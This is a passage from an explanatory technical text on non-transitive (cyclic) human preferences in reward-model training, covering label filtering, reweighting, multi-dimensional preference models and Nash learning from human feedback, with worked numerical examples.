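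Close calls seem to cause many of these cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a GPT-4 Turbo judge produced more cycles when the models it was comparing were similar in strength, as we would expect if it had a fixed ranking and sometimes made mistakes in applying it. The result isn't evidence of how often people produce cycles, but a reward model trained on an AI judge's labels also has to deal with the judge's cycles.

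### Filtering, flipping and reweighting labels

A developer can try to remove cycles before training. *ELSPR* (2025) does this for data used to train AI judges. It represents the comparisons for each question as a network of arrows and filters out preferences that aren't transitive. The goal is a set of labels consistent with a single ranking, much as in a Slater order.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a larger system in which labels come from people, a language model and a reference reward model. If labels form a cycle that contradicts the reference model's scores, the system corrects them or gives them less weight in training. The resulting labels agreed with human judgments on 93% of objective tasks and 84% of subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. These figures measure the whole system, so we don't know how much of the gain came from handling cycles.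 The reference model gives each answer a single score, and single scores cannot form a cycle, so it can never confirm that a cycle in the labels is real.

Filtering can make the results look better while making the model worse. Deleting every comparison of C with A from the 70% cycle lets the scores match the remaining choice rates exactly, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.611. But the scores now imply that people choose A over C 84% of the time, when they actually choose C 70% of the time. The loss on the deleted comparisons is 1.35, and the average over all three pairs is 0.86, which is worse than the 0.693 from giving all three answers the same score. A developer should therefore measure a filtered model on unfiltered labels, and ideally on new ones.

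Filtering takes little effort and is reasonable if the cycle came from mistakes in reporting a real ranking. But as with the kidney answers, deleting any one of the three comparisons leaves a ranking that fits the data equally well, and each deletion puts a different answer first.

Dropping labels because annotators split evenly is also risky, because a 50–50 split can mean either that two answers are equally good or that one contains a serious error few people notice. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't generally distinguish these cases. In his model, an annotator who is half as attentive provides a quarter as much information, so a developer would need about four times as many labels to find the better answer. Comparisons with hidden errors may be the most important to keep, since a reward model should learn to penalise those errors. In a separate dataset of perceptual judgments, Xing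 found that response times contained information about the size of a difference that was missing from single choices.

Developers can also reweight whole types of comparison. Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the score difference by one factor for versions of a model, another for different sizes and a third for models from the same company. They used similar factors for ties, adding six parameters in total. With plain scores, the predicted odds between related models were about 9% too close to even, and the correction roughly halved this error. Most of the improvement in loss came from predicting ties. When the researchers applied factors from older data to newer models, they couldn't establish that the predicted odds between related models had improved. This method keeps all the labels, but it can't reproduce a cycle because each factor only stretches or shrinks a score difference.

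### Models that can represent cycles

A larger reward model still can't represent cycles if it gives each answer a single score. Dong and colleagues split the avoidable loss into the agreement cost and the loss from treating different answers as the same. Representing answers in more detail reduces the second loss but can raise the agreement cost, because telling answers apart exposes cycles among them. In their experiments on synthetic data and on ratings of jokes and sushi, an intermediate level of detail often had the lowest total loss.

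That finding shouldn't discourage developers from using detailed representations. Adding detail to a representation without removing any can't raise the best attainable loss, because the model could ignore the extra detail. A higher total loss must therefore come from how the researchers fitted or tested the models.

To fit a cycle, the model needs more than one number per answer. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced a general preference model that gives each answer a list of numbers. With two numbers each, the chance that people choose A over B is

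σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁),

where σ turns a number into a probability as in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the second number is 1 for every answer, this becomes σ(a₁ − b₁), the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But we can also treat the numbers as coordinates and place A, B and C evenly around a circle. Each answer then beats the next one by the same margin, and with a radius of 0.99 that margin is 70%. The loss falls to 0.611.

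Two numbers per answer are still too few to represent some simple patterns. For example, A, B and C might form a cycle while a fourth answer, D, beats all three. On the circle, D beats only answers in the half-turn that follows it, and answers within a single half-turn always have a consistent order, so A, B and C couldn't form a cycle.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested this pattern on data built from UltraFeedback, a dataset with four answers per prompt and ratings on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The researchers picked three answers that each beat another on a different quality, then added a fourth that beat them all. The two-number model failed to learn the cycle. A model that represents the transitive and cyclic parts of preferences separately learned faster and reached higher accuracy than the general preference model. Both of these models reached 75% accuracy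 before they learned the cycle. A model gets that score by predicting the fourth answer's three comparisons correctly and guessing the other three.

These experiments show that the models can learn cycles that researchers have put in the data, but not that human labels contain enough cycles to justify the extra parameters. Bakshi and colleagues' results on real votes suggest that there aren't enough, at least for comparing whole models. A cyclic model also gives the developer no single score to maximise, so training the chatbot requires a different objective.

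### Training towards answers that nothing beats on average

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024, supplies such an objective. The developer trains a preference model that reads a prompt and two answers and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. The chatbot then plays a game against a rival chatbot, and each tries to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. Liu and colleagues write the objective as

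max over π, min over π′, of P(π preferred to π′),

where π is the chatbot's mix of answers and π′ is the rival's. The best mix is the one whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible.

In the 70% cycle, a chatbot that always answers A loses to C by 70% to 30%, and one that always answers B or C loses to another answer by the same margin. A chatbot that gives each answer a third of the time wins (50% + 70% + 30%) / 3 = 50% of the time against any of them, so no answer or mix of answers beats it on average.

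Nash learning can favour different answers from a reward model. If 80% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, the best mix is A a third of the time, B a sixth and C half. The reward model ranked A first and tied B and C for last. C gets the most weight in the mix because it beats A, the answer a rival would need to exploit B.

Liu and colleagues see this variety as an advantage, because a chatbot that always gives the top-scoring answer leaves out people who prefer another. They prove that, if there are no ties, the chatbot settles on one answer only when a majority prefers it to each alternative. Under their random-ranking model, such an answer becomes rare as the number of possible answers grows. With three annotators, the chance of one existing roughly halves each time that number quadruples.

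But the method protects minorities only when there is no majority favourite. If 51% of people prefer A to everything else, Nash learning always gives A, whatever the other 49% want. The proportions in a mix depend on the margins between pairs of answers and do not match the share of people who favour each answer.

Mixing also makes more sense for some prompts than others. Varying the summaries of a novel does little harm. For a question about drug doses, a cycle among three answers probably means that some annotators missed an error, and a chatbot that gives each answer a third of the time will repeat it. Nash learning doesn't correct the preference model's estimates, so it keeps cycles caused by annotators' mistakes as well as those that reflect their real preferences.

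#### Costs and variants

A reward model needs 16 evaluations to rank 16 answers, while a preference model that reads two answers at once needs 120 to compare every pair. Training a model against an opponent is also harder than training it to maximise a score, and developers usually add penalties that keep both models close to the original. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies this penalised objective to diffusion models, which are best known for generating images.

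Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, developed an algorithm that avoids solving one optimisation problem inside another. They report that it won more comparisons than rival methods after the same number of passes through the data. They judged those comparisons with the preference function they had treated as the truth, so the result is stronger evidence that the algorithm solves the game well than that people would prefer its answers.

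*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) changes the game so that the players move in turn. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) replaces the game with repeated refinement, in which the chatbot takes its current answer and samples a new one that people tend to prefer. In the 70% cycle, the chatbot would keep moving from A to C to B and back to A, spending a third of its time on each.

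### Whether cycles are rare enough to ignore

Most developers train ordinary reward models and ignore cycles, and the evidence supports this for ranking whole chatbots. Bakshi and colleagues had 1.8 million votes, enough to find even a subtle effect among related models, but allowing for cycles barely improved predictions.

That evidence doesn't settle the matter for reward models, because they score answers to a single prompt, while Arena results average votes over many prompts. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on half the prompts and the reverse on the other half, the averages are all 50% and the cycles disappear. Averaging can also create cycles. If everyone ranks three models A, B, C on coding prompts, B, C, A on history and C, A, B on poetry, the average over equal numbers of each is cyclic, even though the preferences on each prompt are not.

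Weak cycles do little harm. If each majority is 55%, agreement falls by only 0.005, and a chatbot that always gives one of the answers loses to another by 55% to 45%. The harm from ignoring a cycle depends on the size of the majorities, and disappears if a majority prefers some other answer to all three. A developer's time may be better spent on hidden errors, which can distort a reward model even when every majority is right.

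The best way to find out whether strong cycles are common is to collect the missing triples. A developer could take 200 prompts with three answers each and have nine annotators judge all three pairs, then repeat one pair later, for a total of 7,200 judgments. The developer could use the repeats to estimate how many cycles to expect from slips. If individual annotators produce many more cycles than that, they should see their three choices together and have a chance to revise them. If the annotators are consistent but their majorities form cycles, revision won't help, and the developer has to choose a voting rule or give different people different answers.
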